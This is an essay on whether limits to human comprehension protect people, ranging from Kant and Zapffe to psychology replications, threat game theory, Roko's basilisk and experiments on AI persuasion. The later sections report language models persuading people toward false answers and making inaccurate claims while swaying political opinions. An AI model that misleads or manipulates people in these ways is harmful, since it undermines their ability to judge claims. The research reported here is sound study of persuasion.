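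### Locke's microscopic eyes

In the first volume of *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, Locke argued that God had fitted our senses to practical life. He wrote that if our hearing were a thousand times sharper, we would sleep worse in the quietest retreat than we now would in the middle of a sea battle. He also imagined a man whose eyes were thousands of times more powerful than the best microscope. The man could see the tiny parts of a clock spring and discover what makes it elastic, but he couldn't take in the dial and tell the time. He might not be able to bear daylight, and he would struggle to talk to others about colours because gold would no longer look yellow to him.

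The man would suffer because he had lost ordinary sight, not because he understood the spring. Locke partly recognised this, because he went on to speculate that angels might be able to reshape their eyes at will, and said that a man who could do so would know far more than everyone else. The trouble comes from having eyes stuck at one magnification, since a watchmaker with a microscope can study the spring and then look up to read the dial.

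### Kant's argument that certainty would destroy virtue

Kant argued that people can neither prove nor disprove that God exists or that the soul is immortal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Philosophy of Religion* (2004), he set limits to knowledge partly to make room for faith. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he argued that knowing these things would be disastrous for morality.

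Kant's argument depends on a distinction between duty and inclination. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices because cheating would drive away customers does the right thing, but out of inclination, meaning a desire for his own happiness. Kant thought an action has moral worth only if the person does it from duty, because it is right. He also thought that people ought to strive for the "highest good", in which everyone is perfectly virtuous and as happy as they deserve to be. He reasoned that since we ought to strive for it, it must be possible.

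Shaul (2024), in *Kant on the 'Wise Adaptation' of Our Cognitive Faculties*, reconstructs the argument in detail. In shortened form, it runs as follows.

1. If people knew that God exists and that the soul is immortal, they would know that God will reward virtue and punish vice.
2. Hope and fear would then always be enough to make them do what duty requires.
3. They would therefore never experience a conflict between inclination and duty.
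4. Without that conflict, they would never need to develop their reason to resist their inclinations.
5. So they would never develop it.
6. They would then act only from inclination and never from duty.
7. None of their actions would have moral worth, so they would have none themselves, and the highest good would be impossible.
8. In fact, people cannot know these things, so our faculties do not make the highest good impossible in this way.

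Kant concluded that our faculties are "wisely adapted" to our moral calling. He thought that people who were certain about God would behave perfectly, but like puppets, making the right gestures with no life in them.

Shaul takes Kant's phrase "wisely adapted" to mean only that our ignorance leaves the highest good possible. Other scholars had read the passage as an argument that we lack knowledge of God, or that a rational God could have reasons to stay hidden. Shaul thinks Kant assumes our ignorance and tries to show that it does us good. On this reading, the passage is an unusually explicit claim that a limit protects us.

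The second step looks doubtful, because many people who firmly believe in divine punishment still do wrong. Jens Timmermann defends it on Kant's behalf by noting that Kant regards happiness as the greatest and most lasting satisfaction of all our inclinations together, so a passing temptation could not outweigh eternal punishment. But people may not give every year of their future equal weight. Suppose someone cares 10 percent less about each year than about the year before it, and expects a punishment that starts in 40 years and never ends. The whole punishment would matter to them now about as much as 0.9⁴⁰/(1 − 0.9), or 0.15, years of the same punishment starting today. That is less than two months, which a strong temptation might well outweigh.

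### Whether a sense of duty needs conflict

Eric Watkins disputes the fifth and sixth steps. As Shaul explains, Watkins first objects that people can develop an ability they don't need. Parents first teach children with rewards and punishments, and the children later learn to do things because they are right. Kant describes moral education similarly, with hope of gain and fear of loss serving as "leading-strings" until the pupil is ready for the moral motive. Perhaps people who were certain of heaven could likewise learn to do what is right because it is right, rather than for the reward.

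Watkins also objects that, on Kant's own view, people can always do what they ought to do. People ought to act from duty, so even hardened criminals can do so, whatever their desires and however little practice they have had. Knowing that God will punish wrongdoing would give people another motive for doing right without taking away their freedom to do right for its own sake.

Timmermann and Paytas (2019), in *Of Providence and Puppet Shows*, reply that people discover this freedom only when duty conflicts with self-interest. They rely on Kant's example of a man who claims that he cannot resist his lust. If he knew he would hang for it immediately afterwards, he would find that he could resist, because he wants to live even more. But suppose a prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an innocent man. He may not know what he would do, but he has to admit that he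 *could* refuse. He realises that he can act against even his strongest desire because it is right to do so.

According to Paytas, someone who has had this kind of experience can also act from duty when duty and self-interest agree, but someone to whom they had always seemed to agree could not. If the man were certain of God's judgement, he would know that refusing the prince was in his own long-term interest, so he would not learn from the threat that he could act for any other reason. He might still be tempted to give in, but resisting would teach him only that he can put his future interests first, as a dieter learns by resisting cake.

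This version of the argument doesn't need the doubtful second step. Paytas accepts that people who were certain of God could still sin, as the apostle Paul did despite having little doubt. But they would never believe that doing right could leave them worse off overall.

Shaul asks why people would need to experience the conflict themselves when they could imagine it. Kant recommends telling a boy of around ten the story of an honest man who refuses to join in slandering an innocent person, such as Anne Boleyn, whom Henry VIII accused. The man turns down gifts and high rank. His friends then abandon him, his relatives threaten to disinherit him, and a prince threatens his life, while his own family begs him to yield. Kant expects the boy to admire the man more and more and to wish he could be such a man, though the boy has given up nothing himself.

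A boy who was certain of God would know that the honest man would lose nothing in the end, so the story might not move him. Kant says that virtue is worth so much in the story only because it requires so much sacrifice. But the boy could imagine a man who lacked his certainty, just as children imagine worlds with different rules when they hear fairy tales. Paytas and Timmermann could answer that such stories move only people who have felt a similar conflict. Shaul finds that answer uncertain at best, since Kant often writes as if thinking of the moral law were enough to awaken respect for it.

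Shaul does not decide whether the argument succeeds, because that depends on unsettled questions about Kant's views on motivation and moral development. Watkins's second objection seems the stronger of the two. If people can act from duty whatever their circumstances, certainty about God might make virtue rare but could not make it impossible. But Kant claims that no action would come from duty if we had that certainty.

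Even if the reply to Watkins succeeds, it might justify ignorance only for a time. Once people had felt the conflict and learned to respect duty, proof of God's existence might do them no harm. Paytas suggests that respect may need constant renewal. Shaul suggests instead that God could not, or would not, change people's faculties partway through their lives.

Kant's argument also concerns certainty, not comprehension. People can already understand the idea of a God who rewards and punishes, but they cannot prove that such a God exists. Kant wrote that whatever we can prove is as certain to us as what we see. If a more capable mind produced a proof of God's existence that people could check but not follow, they would have the certainty that worried him without understanding why the conclusion was true. Timmermann argues in *Why Some Things Must Remain Unknown* (2015) that a proof of God's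 nonexistence would be just as fatal to the pursuit of the highest good. On his reading, uncertainty protects people both from knowing that God exists and from knowing that he does not.

### What remains without Kant's ethics

Readers who judge actions by their consequences could accept much of Kant's description and draw the opposite conclusion. If everyone were certain of God and therefore never broke the moral law, there would be no murder. Ignorance would then protect the moral worth of potential murderers, but it would also allow some of them to kill. Paytas extends the argument to suffering in general, suggesting that a world without seemingly unnecessary suffering would make belief in God too easy. Anyone who does not put moral worth above everything else is likely to think that protecting it nowhere near justifies such harm.

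Part of the argument still holds. Most of us value friends who would help us even if they lost something by doing so. If every kindness brought a certain and enormous reward, we couldn't tell whether our friends would be kind without it, and they might not know either. That would be a real loss of evidence about people's motives, though their affection could be just as strong as before.

If no God rewards and punishes us, better faculties could not have given us the knowledge that worried Kant. They might have proved that there is no such God, or proved nothing. People who doubt that such a God exists therefore have little reason to think that this limit on our knowledge has protected them from anything.

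### Lovecraft and Zapffe on unbearable truths

The narrator of H. P. Lovecraft's horror story "The Call of Cthulhu" (1928) begins by calling "the inability of the human mind to correlate all its contents" the most merciful thing in the world. He says that the sciences have done little harm so far because each has gone its own way. He predicts that when someone eventually fits their findings together, people will either go mad at what they learn about their place in the universe or flee into a new dark age. He has already glimpsed this truth himself, after connecting an old newspaper item with a dead professor's notes.

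The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence, but its opening clearly describes a capacity limit. The narrator could understand the newspaper and the notes separately, and the horror came from combining them. Swanson's discovery about fish oil also came from combining separate sources. Such a limit would protect people only until a more capable mind made the connection and told them.

The Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe gave a different account in his essay "The Last Messiah" (1933). He thought that people already understand too much. They know that they will die, and they want their lives to have a meaning that nature does not provide. He compared human consciousness to the antlers of an extinct giant deer, which he believed had grown too large for the animal's own good. Most people avoid despair, he argued, by artificially limiting what they are conscious of. He described four ways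 in which they do this:

- In *isolation*, people keep disturbing thoughts out of their minds and conversations. Adults might avoid mentioning death in front of children, for example.
- In *anchoring*, they attach themselves to something that seems firm and gives life a purpose, such as a family, a church or a nation.
- In *distraction*, they keep their attention busy with a constant supply of new impressions.
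- In *sublimation*, they turn their distress into something of value, such as a work of art. Zapffe regarded his own essay as an example.

Lovecraft's narrator thinks people have been spared because they have not put the facts together, while Zapffe thinks they know the facts and avoid thinking about them. Neither offers much evidence that people would break down if they faced the facts. Psychologists have tested related claims by reminding people of death, giving them bad news about their health, and measuring how they respond to others' suffering.

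### Reminding people that they will die

In the 1980s the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory, which holds that people cope with their fear of death partly by holding on to their culture's values. This is close to what Zapffe called anchoring. If the theory is right, people should defend those values more strongly after a reminder of death. Howard, Alvarez and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Americans who had received a subtle reminder more strongly preferred people with pro-American opinions to people with anti-American ones.

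Hundreds of experiments appeared to support the theory, and a 2010 review put the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who had received the reminder would have about a 71 percent chance of defending their culture more strongly than a randomly chosen person who hadn't, compared with 50 percent if the reminder made no difference.

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 1994 experiment with more than 2,000 participants in 21 laboratories, some of which had advice from the original researchers. Participants wrote about either their own death or watching television, then rated two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. An effect of that size would lower the figure of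 71 percent to 52 percent, barely better than chance.

Supporters of the theory objected that Klein and colleagues had included samples smaller than their own published plan allowed. Other researchers therefore repeated the analysis with different sets of studies and starting assumptions. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, most of these analyses gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed attempts to replicate it, one with 101 participants in Norway and one with 784 in the United States.

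Selective publication may explain why the earlier evidence looked so strong. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, notes that hardly any of the effects collected in a review of these studies were below zero. If the true effect were 0.07, about 40 percent of experiments with 25 people in each group would give a result below zero by chance. Many disappointing results were probably never published, since the large replications make a much larger true effect unlikely.

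Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, confirmed that reminders of death make people think about it. They tested 3,447 participants in 22 laboratories across 11 countries, and found a stronger effect when they measured it immediately than when they waited. This counts against the general view among terror management theorists that people first push thoughts of death away and the thoughts return later. The result looks more like ordinary forgetting than like Zapffe's isolation.

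These experiments give little support to the claim that people need strong defences against the thought of death, but they don't refute it. People learn nothing new from writing about death for a few minutes, and someone whose defences were always working might not react to such a mild reminder. A better test would be to give people frightening information they didn't already have.

### Telling people their risk of Alzheimer's disease

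Robert Green and colleagues ran a test of this kind in a randomised trial published in 2009. They recruited 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with Alzheimer's disease. A variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of the disease without making it certain, and at the time doctors had no proven way to prevent it. The researchers told 111 participants which variants they had and did not tell the other 51. Over the following year, they measured anxiety, depression and distress about the genetic test on scales where higher scores are worse.

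| Average score over the year | Told their result | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Depression | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Distress about the test | 6.9 | 7.5 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. People who learned they carried the riskier variant also did not differ significantly from those who learned nothing. But they were more distressed about the test than people who received good news, which suggests that they understood their result.

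With groups of this size, the margin of error on each comparison is about a third of a standard deviation. A large average harm is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one. It could also have missed a rare but severe reaction. If one person in 200 reacted very badly to their result, there would be a 57 percent chance that a group of 111 included no such person. The participants had also volunteered for a study of genetic risk, which people who dread such news may be less likely to do, and they received counselling with their results.

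A raised risk of one disease is also a much smaller shock than the revelation Lovecraft had in mind, and no trial has tested a truth like that. But most of the people who received bad news in the trial seem to have coped, which suggests that a frightening truth about oneself need not do lasting harm, even when one can do little about it.

### Feeling less for eight children than for one

People are often less moved by the suffering of many than by the suffering of one, which might reflect a limit of the mind. We can picture one hungry child but not a million. Thinking about each of a million children for one second would take more than 11 days without sleep. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have suggested that our emotions respond to vivid individuals and not to large groups or statistics.

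People may instead hold back their feelings because they expect a large group's needs to overwhelm them. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne compared the two explanations in *Escaping affect* (2011), which reports three experiments. In the first, they showed people either one or eight child refugees from Darfur, in Sudan. Some participants expected the researchers to ask them later to donate money. Only these participants felt less compassion for the eight children than for the one.

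This result is hard to explain as an incapacity. If people cannot feel as much for eight children as for one, whether they expect to be asked for money should make no difference. In the second experiment, the drop in compassion appeared only in people who were good at controlling their emotions. If emotion failed to respond to groups, the drop should not depend on this skill. In the third, Cameron and Payne told some participants to reduce their emotions and others to let themselves feel them. Only those who tried to reduce their emotions felt less for the group.

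The experiments studied groups of eight, and the results may not hold for a million people. Nobody could look at a million faces the way they can look at eight on a page, so a real limit may become more important as the numbers grow. But it would still be a limit on feeling rather than comprehension. Anyone who can count understands that a famine threatening a million people is a thousand times larger than one threatening a thousand, and can send aid on that basis without feeling a thousand times sadder.

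The numbness in the first experiment may also have protected the participants' money more than their peace of mind, since it appeared only when helping might cost them money. It harms the victims, because people who feel less are likely to give less.

### Refusing to attend

In the cases that Zapffe described and Cameron and Payne studied, people mostly understand the truth they are avoiding. They have to recognise a thought as disturbing before they can turn their attention away from it. Refusing to attend to a thought, sometimes without noticing, is very different from being unable to comprehend it. A dog has no need to avoid thinking about the death of the sun, because it cannot comprehend that the sun will die.

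Refusing to learn something can be reasonable. Most people who know they may have inherited Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, choose not to take the test that would tell them. They know what the result would mean, and some would rather live with the uncertainty. They can also change their minds, for example when deciding whether to have children. A limit on comprehension would take that choice away.

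But refusing to pay attention is a weak safeguard. A relative can reveal a test result by mistake, and a newspaper photograph can make someone face a famine they have ignored for months. People may also look away most readily when somebody needs their help, as the participants who expected to be asked for money did.

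## Whether a limited mind is harder to threaten or persuade

People who understood less might be harder to manipulate, because threats and arguments work only through what their target understands. A mugger who demands a wallet in a language his victim doesn't speak may leave with nothing, or he may use his knife. But someone making a threat or an argument wants to be understood, and can try again with a simpler message.

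### Threats that don't get through

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat works only if the victim understands both what the threatener wants and what will happen otherwise. A parent cannot threaten a child who is crying too loudly to hear. Criminals cannot make a witness in custody give false evidence if they have no way to tell him what to say, even if he can guess what they would do to him for refusing. Schelling counted a practised inability to hear or comprehend as one of the things that can give someone an advantage in a conflict.

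A small calculation shows how large the advantage is. Suppose a threatener gains 10 if the victim obeys and pays 20 to carry out the threat, perhaps because he risks prison. Suppose also that a victim who understands always obeys, and that the threatener has committed himself to punishing one who doesn't. If q is the chance that the victim will not understand, the threatener can expect to gain

10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q

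This is above zero only if q is below one third. In general, if he gains G from obedience and loses C by punishing, threatening is worthwhile only if q is below G/(G + C). Not understanding is therefore weak protection against someone who loses little by punishing. If he loses 1 instead of 20, threatening is worthwhile as long as q is below 10/11, or about 91 percent.

The threatener can act only on his own estimate of q. If he thinks it is 10 percent, he expects to gain 7 and makes the threat, even if this victim could never understand it. Suppose the victim would lose 10 by obeying and 50 by being punished. A victim who understands the threat obeys and loses 10, while one who cannot understand it loses nothing if the threatener knows this and 50 if he doesn't. On average, being unable to understand is better for the victim only if there is more than an 80 percent chance that the threatener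 knows.

People who make threats have good reason to be suspicious when a target seems not to understand, because that is easy to fake. A shopkeeper who doesn't want to pay a gang for "protection" can pretend not to speak their language, but the gang can bring an interpreter, or break a window and point to the till. A limit that everyone can see is more convincing. Kidnappers know that a baby can't understand a threat, so they threaten its parents instead.

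Someone who cannot understand threats may also miss warnings and offers. For example, a person who cannot read the sign on an electric fence may touch the fence and get the shock the sign was meant to prevent.

### Blackmail by an imagined agent

Some people worry about threats in which the threatener sends no message and may not yet exist. Such threats are called acausal blackmail, because the blackmailer does nothing that could cause the victim to obey. The best-known version appeared in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Readers later named it Roko's basilisk, after the user who posted it.

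1. A person imagines a powerful future agent that would punish anyone who had thought of it and not helped to create it.
2. If the agent ever exists, it can work out what the person knew and did.
3. The person decides whether to help by predicting whether the agent will punish.
4. If people can predict this reliably, an agent that punishes will have received more help than one that doesn't. It therefore has a reason to be the kind of agent that punishes, although it cannot change the past.

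Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post. He had warned its author that thinking about such agents in enough detail is what would give them a motive for blackmail. Some people find this reassuring because they doubt any human could think about a vastly more capable agent in that much detail.

The earlier calculation shows why this might protect people. Let a be the chance that someone helps if the agent really will punish refusal, and b the chance that they help if it won't. With the same gains and costs, an agent that punishes can expect 10a − 20(1 − a), and one that doesn't can expect 10b. Punishing pays only if

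3a − 2 > b

Someone who could predict the agent perfectly would help only if it was going to punish, so a would be 1, b would be 0, and punishing would benefit the agent. But most people who are frightened by the idea would be equally frightened whatever the agent eventually did. For them a equals b, so the condition can never hold. The agent gets whatever help their fear produces and gains nothing more by punishing anyone.

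One reply is that a rough prediction might be enough. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, punishing benefits the agent, although the person is often wrong. Shopkeepers can predict that a gang will burn down a shop without knowing much about how its members think, but they have seen what the gang did to other shops. Nobody has seen how a future agent behaves, so people would have to work out its policy by reasoning alone, and they can also reason that punishing anyone would be pointless once the agent exists.

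Another reply is that the limit may not last. A person might ask a more capable system what a future agent would do and rely on the answer without following the reasoning. The person would then have a reliable prediction, and the blackmail could work.

Refusing to give in is a better defence. If someone would never obey, a and b are both 0, and an agent that punishes them loses 20 and gains nothing. The better the agent predicts people, the more clearly it will see this. People can also imagine an agent that punishes them for helping, and without evidence for one agent over the other, they have no reason to obey either one. A more capable mind could use these defences too. The people most likely to suffer may be those who understand the threat well enough to fear it but don't see what is wrong with it.

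### McGuire's model of persuasion

In 1968 the psychologist William McGuire proposed a model of persuasion in which people with a moderate grasp of a message can be the easiest to persuade. On his account, a message changes someone's attitude only if they take it in, which requires attention and comprehension, and then yield to it:

P(attitude change) = P(taking it in) × P(yielding)

People who understand more are more likely to follow a complicated argument, but they are also more likely to notice its faults, which makes them less likely to accept it.

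For example, suppose comprehension, c, runs from 0 to 1. For a difficult message, let the chance of taking it in be c and the chance of yielding to it be 1 − 0.8c. For a simple message, let the chance of yielding be the same but the chance of taking it in be 0.8 + 0.2c, since almost anyone can follow it.

| Comprehension | Takes in the difficult message | Yields after taking it in | Persuaded by the difficult message | Persuaded by the simple message |
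|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 84% | 17% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 68% | 27% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 52% | 31% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 36% | 29% | 35% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

On a graph, the results for the difficult message form a hump, with a peak of about 31 percent a little above the middle of the scale. People at the bottom are safe because they don't understand the argument. But the hump depends on the numbers. If the chance of yielding fell only to 60 percent at the top of the scale, the people who understood most would be the easiest to persuade. When comprehension and yielding both change in a straight line, as they do here, the peak falls inside the scale only if the people who understand most yield less than half as readily as those who understand least.

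The people who comprehend least have no protection against a simple message, and a persuader who can choose the message will choose one the audience can follow.

Alice Eagly and Rebecca Warren tested McGuire's model in 1976 using messages that either supported a conclusion with complex arguments or just stated it. As McGuire would predict, more intelligent people were relatively easier to persuade when the message contained arguments, and relatively harder when it didn't. Chaiken (1980) cites their work among the evidence that people are often more likely to change their opinions when they understand a message well.

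In 1992 Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood combined the results of many studies and found that people with moderate self-esteem were the easiest to influence, while more intelligent people were harder to influence than less intelligent people. The intelligence finding is compatible with McGuire's model if most of the messages were easy to follow, as experimenters' messages tend to be. But it doesn't support the idea that less intelligent people are safer.

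Reception may also matter less than McGuire thought. *Competence, counterarguing, and attitude change* (1969) reports two studies and proposes that competence protects people by helping them think of counterarguments, not by affecting what they take in. Chaiken notes that distracting people often makes a message more persuasive, because it stops them from criticising it. If comprehension made people vulnerable, distraction should make the message less persuasive.

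People can also be persuaded by things that take very little comprehension. In an experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), students heard a proposal to make them pass a new exam to graduate. The quality of the arguments mattered most when the exam might affect them personally, but the expertise of the proposal's source was the main influence when the exam was ten years away. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) found that longer messages were more persuasive to people who could recall little about the subject and were less able to judge the arguments. Length had little effect on people who could recall a lot.

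### Declining arguments one cannot evaluate

People who know they are bad at judging arguments can decide not to be moved by them. Scott Alexander defends this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which proposes a radically different ancient history, and found it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped changing his mind only after reading other eccentric historians, who were almost as convincing but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to accept what professional archaeologists believe.

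His experience fits the middle of McGuire's hump. He understood enough to follow Velikovsky's case but didn't know enough to find the mistakes.

Alexander justifies his policy with a point about probability. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a claim is true after someone hears a convincing argument for it:

new odds = old odds × P(convincing if true) / P(convincing if false)

If false claims come with equally convincing arguments, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change, so even a convincing argument is no evidence for the claim.

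*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which a persuader argued with someone who had chosen a different answer to a question. Language models succeeded 81 percent of the time when they argued for the true answer and 71 percent when they argued for a false one. Human persuaders succeeded 59 and 34 percent of the time. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 1.14 for language models and 1.74 for people. Someone who thinks an answer has a 50 percent chance of being right should therefore raise that to 53 percent if a language model convinces them, and to 63 percent if a person does. Someone who gives a strange theory a 1 percent chance should stay below 2 percent in either case.

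These figures come close to Alexander's premise for language models, but not for people. They also depended on how sure the participants were. In the first round of trials, participants were 90 percent confident on average, and language models won with false answers 60 percent of the time. In the last round, average confidence was 47 percent, and the models won with false answers 78 percent of the time, almost as often as with true ones.

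Alexander's policy depends on people knowing that their comprehension is limited and knowing whom to trust instead, rather than on the limit itself.

### Following a tradition without knowing why

Many traditions also work better if people don't trust their own reasoning. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solid parts for two days before baking them. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, so a woman who experimented might decide that the other steps were unnecessary. The remaining cyanide would slowly poison her family, and it could take years for anyone to notice.

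She is safer if she follows the tradition without question. Following it protects her, not her failure to understand the recipe, since that failure makes the shortcut tempting. A chemist who understood how each step removes cyanide would know which steps to keep, and might find a quicker method that was also safe.

A tradition that nobody understands can also fail without anyone noticing. The Royal Navy learned to prevent scurvy by giving sailors lemon juice, but did not know that the vitamin C in it was what worked. During the nineteenth century the navy switched to limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and pumped the juice through copper pipes, which destroyed most of what was left. Nobody noticed because ships had become so fast that few sailors were at sea long enough to fall ill. An Arctic expedition set out in 1875 with plenty of lime juice, and its members still got scurvy. After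 several similar failures, people wrongly concluded that citrus did not prevent the disease.

### The cost of rejecting true arguments

Someone who ignores every argument they cannot evaluate will also ignore the true ones. Alexander gives the example of doctors. Critics blame them for neglecting new research, even though by some estimates 50 to 90 percent of medical studies are wrong. Suppose 70 out of 100 convincing studies are wrong. A doctor who acts on all of them makes 70 mistakes, and one who ignores them all misses 30 improvements. Doctors do better by waiting for others to repeat the studies and review the results.

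That solution works only if somebody can evaluate the evidence. Alexander grants that only people who take unusual arguments seriously can discover that a basic, widely shared belief is wrong. If everyone adopted his policy, nobody would correct the experts. If a more capable mind produced arguments that even the experts could not judge, people who declined them all would avoid being misled by the false ones but would learn nothing from the true ones.

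### How AI systems change people's opinions

Recent experiments provide much better evidence about persuasion by AI systems. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. They measured persuasion in points on the scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

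The most effective strategy was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Conversations with more factual claims were generally more persuasive, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI systems also persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts.

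About 81 percent of the claims were accurate overall, but the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 percent to 62 percent when the researchers told it to use information. False claims do not seem to explain its success at persuading people, since telling another model to make things up did not make that model significantly more persuasive. A persuasive system can also be accurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the earlier models, and 95.7 percent of its claims met the standard for accuracy.

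### Beating expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and people were in text conversations that lasted about 14 minutes. The people included members of the public, people who had done well in a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (including four world champions) and 19 professional canvassers. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

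| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

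The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With these limits, the number of claims it made in each conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12.

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

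These results call for some caution. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies and found too little evidence to say whether language models or people were more persuasive overall. In Hackenburg's experiments, participants were paid to talk to strangers, and outside a survey many people would leave. Averages can also hide differences between people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message and found that about half barely changed their minds. The others changed their minds a good deal early on, then moved partly back towards their original opinions.

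When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

### Whether persuasion needs comprehension

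The participants had to understand what the AI wrote, since a message in an unknown language would have persuaded hardly anyone. But they cannot have weighed everything it told them. It made 37 claims in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds, and people spent part of that time writing their own replies. Working memory holds only three to five chunks of information at once.

They were also very bad at spotting false claims. How much they suspected their partner of lying or making things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. This resembles the earlier finding that a long message sways people who know little about its subject.

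Knowing more about the issue helped only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about it and 5.4 among those who knew more. Slowing the AI down helped much more, but the experiment doesn't show why. People may have been less convinced because they saw fewer claims, or they may have had more time to think of objections. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of claims the same and varying only the time people have to consider them. They could also ask participants to explain the arguments afterwards, and see whether those who couldn't had changed their minds just as much.

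Getting people to act may depend even less on what they learn. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, the versions of the conversation that left people feeling they had learned more also changed their opinions more (a correlation of 0.87), but did not get more signatures (−0.15). In the second, giving information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The AI mainly got signatures from people who were already sympathetic, and they may have needed only some encouragement.

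The persuader may not need to understand its target well either. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) suggests that both people and language models can persuade with rehearsed, general-purpose arguments, without working out what a particular listener believes or wants. Having a mind that is hard to read would then give a person little protection, because the same arguments could still work on them.

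These experiments suggest that people must be able to follow a claim to be persuaded by it, but don't need to be able to judge it. Almost every adult can follow claims on most subjects without being able to judge them, and a persuader can make its claims easier to follow. Understanding more can help people resist persuasion, even if they learn only that someone is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that a chatbot was less persuasive when people were told it was trying to persuade them, although most of what it said was accurate.

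## Whether difficulty keeps dangerous knowledge out of reach

A persuader can succeed with people who cannot judge its claims, but someone who wants to build a weapon seems to need to get the facts right, because a device based on a mistake usually doesn't work. If most people who want to do great harm cannot master the means, that difficulty protects everyone else.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some of these hazards harm the person who has the knowledge. A witness who can identify a murderer becomes a target, which Bostrom called a knowing-too-much hazard. Unbearable truths, if there are any, would also harm the people who learned them. In an enemy hazard, by contrast, information makes an adversary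 more dangerous to others, as when a burglar learns what time a family gets home.

People have a reason to avoid knowledge that would hurt them, and many do. But a burglar has a reason to seek out a family's timetable, because he can use it to break in while they are out. Protection against an enemy hazard, where knowledge helps someone harm others, therefore can't depend on the knower's reluctance. It has to stop the burglar from getting the information or using it.

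How much someone must understand to use dangerous information depends on its form. Bostrom distinguished a data hazard, such as a detailed blueprint, from an idea hazard, such as the bare suggestion that splitting atoms could power a bomb. A well-prepared physicist may need only the idea, while others may be unable to use even the blueprint. Bostrom added that drawing attention to information can be hazardous even when it is already public, because someone who wants to do harm faces a huge number of possible methods, and pointing out the most effective one saves them the search.

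### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent anything.

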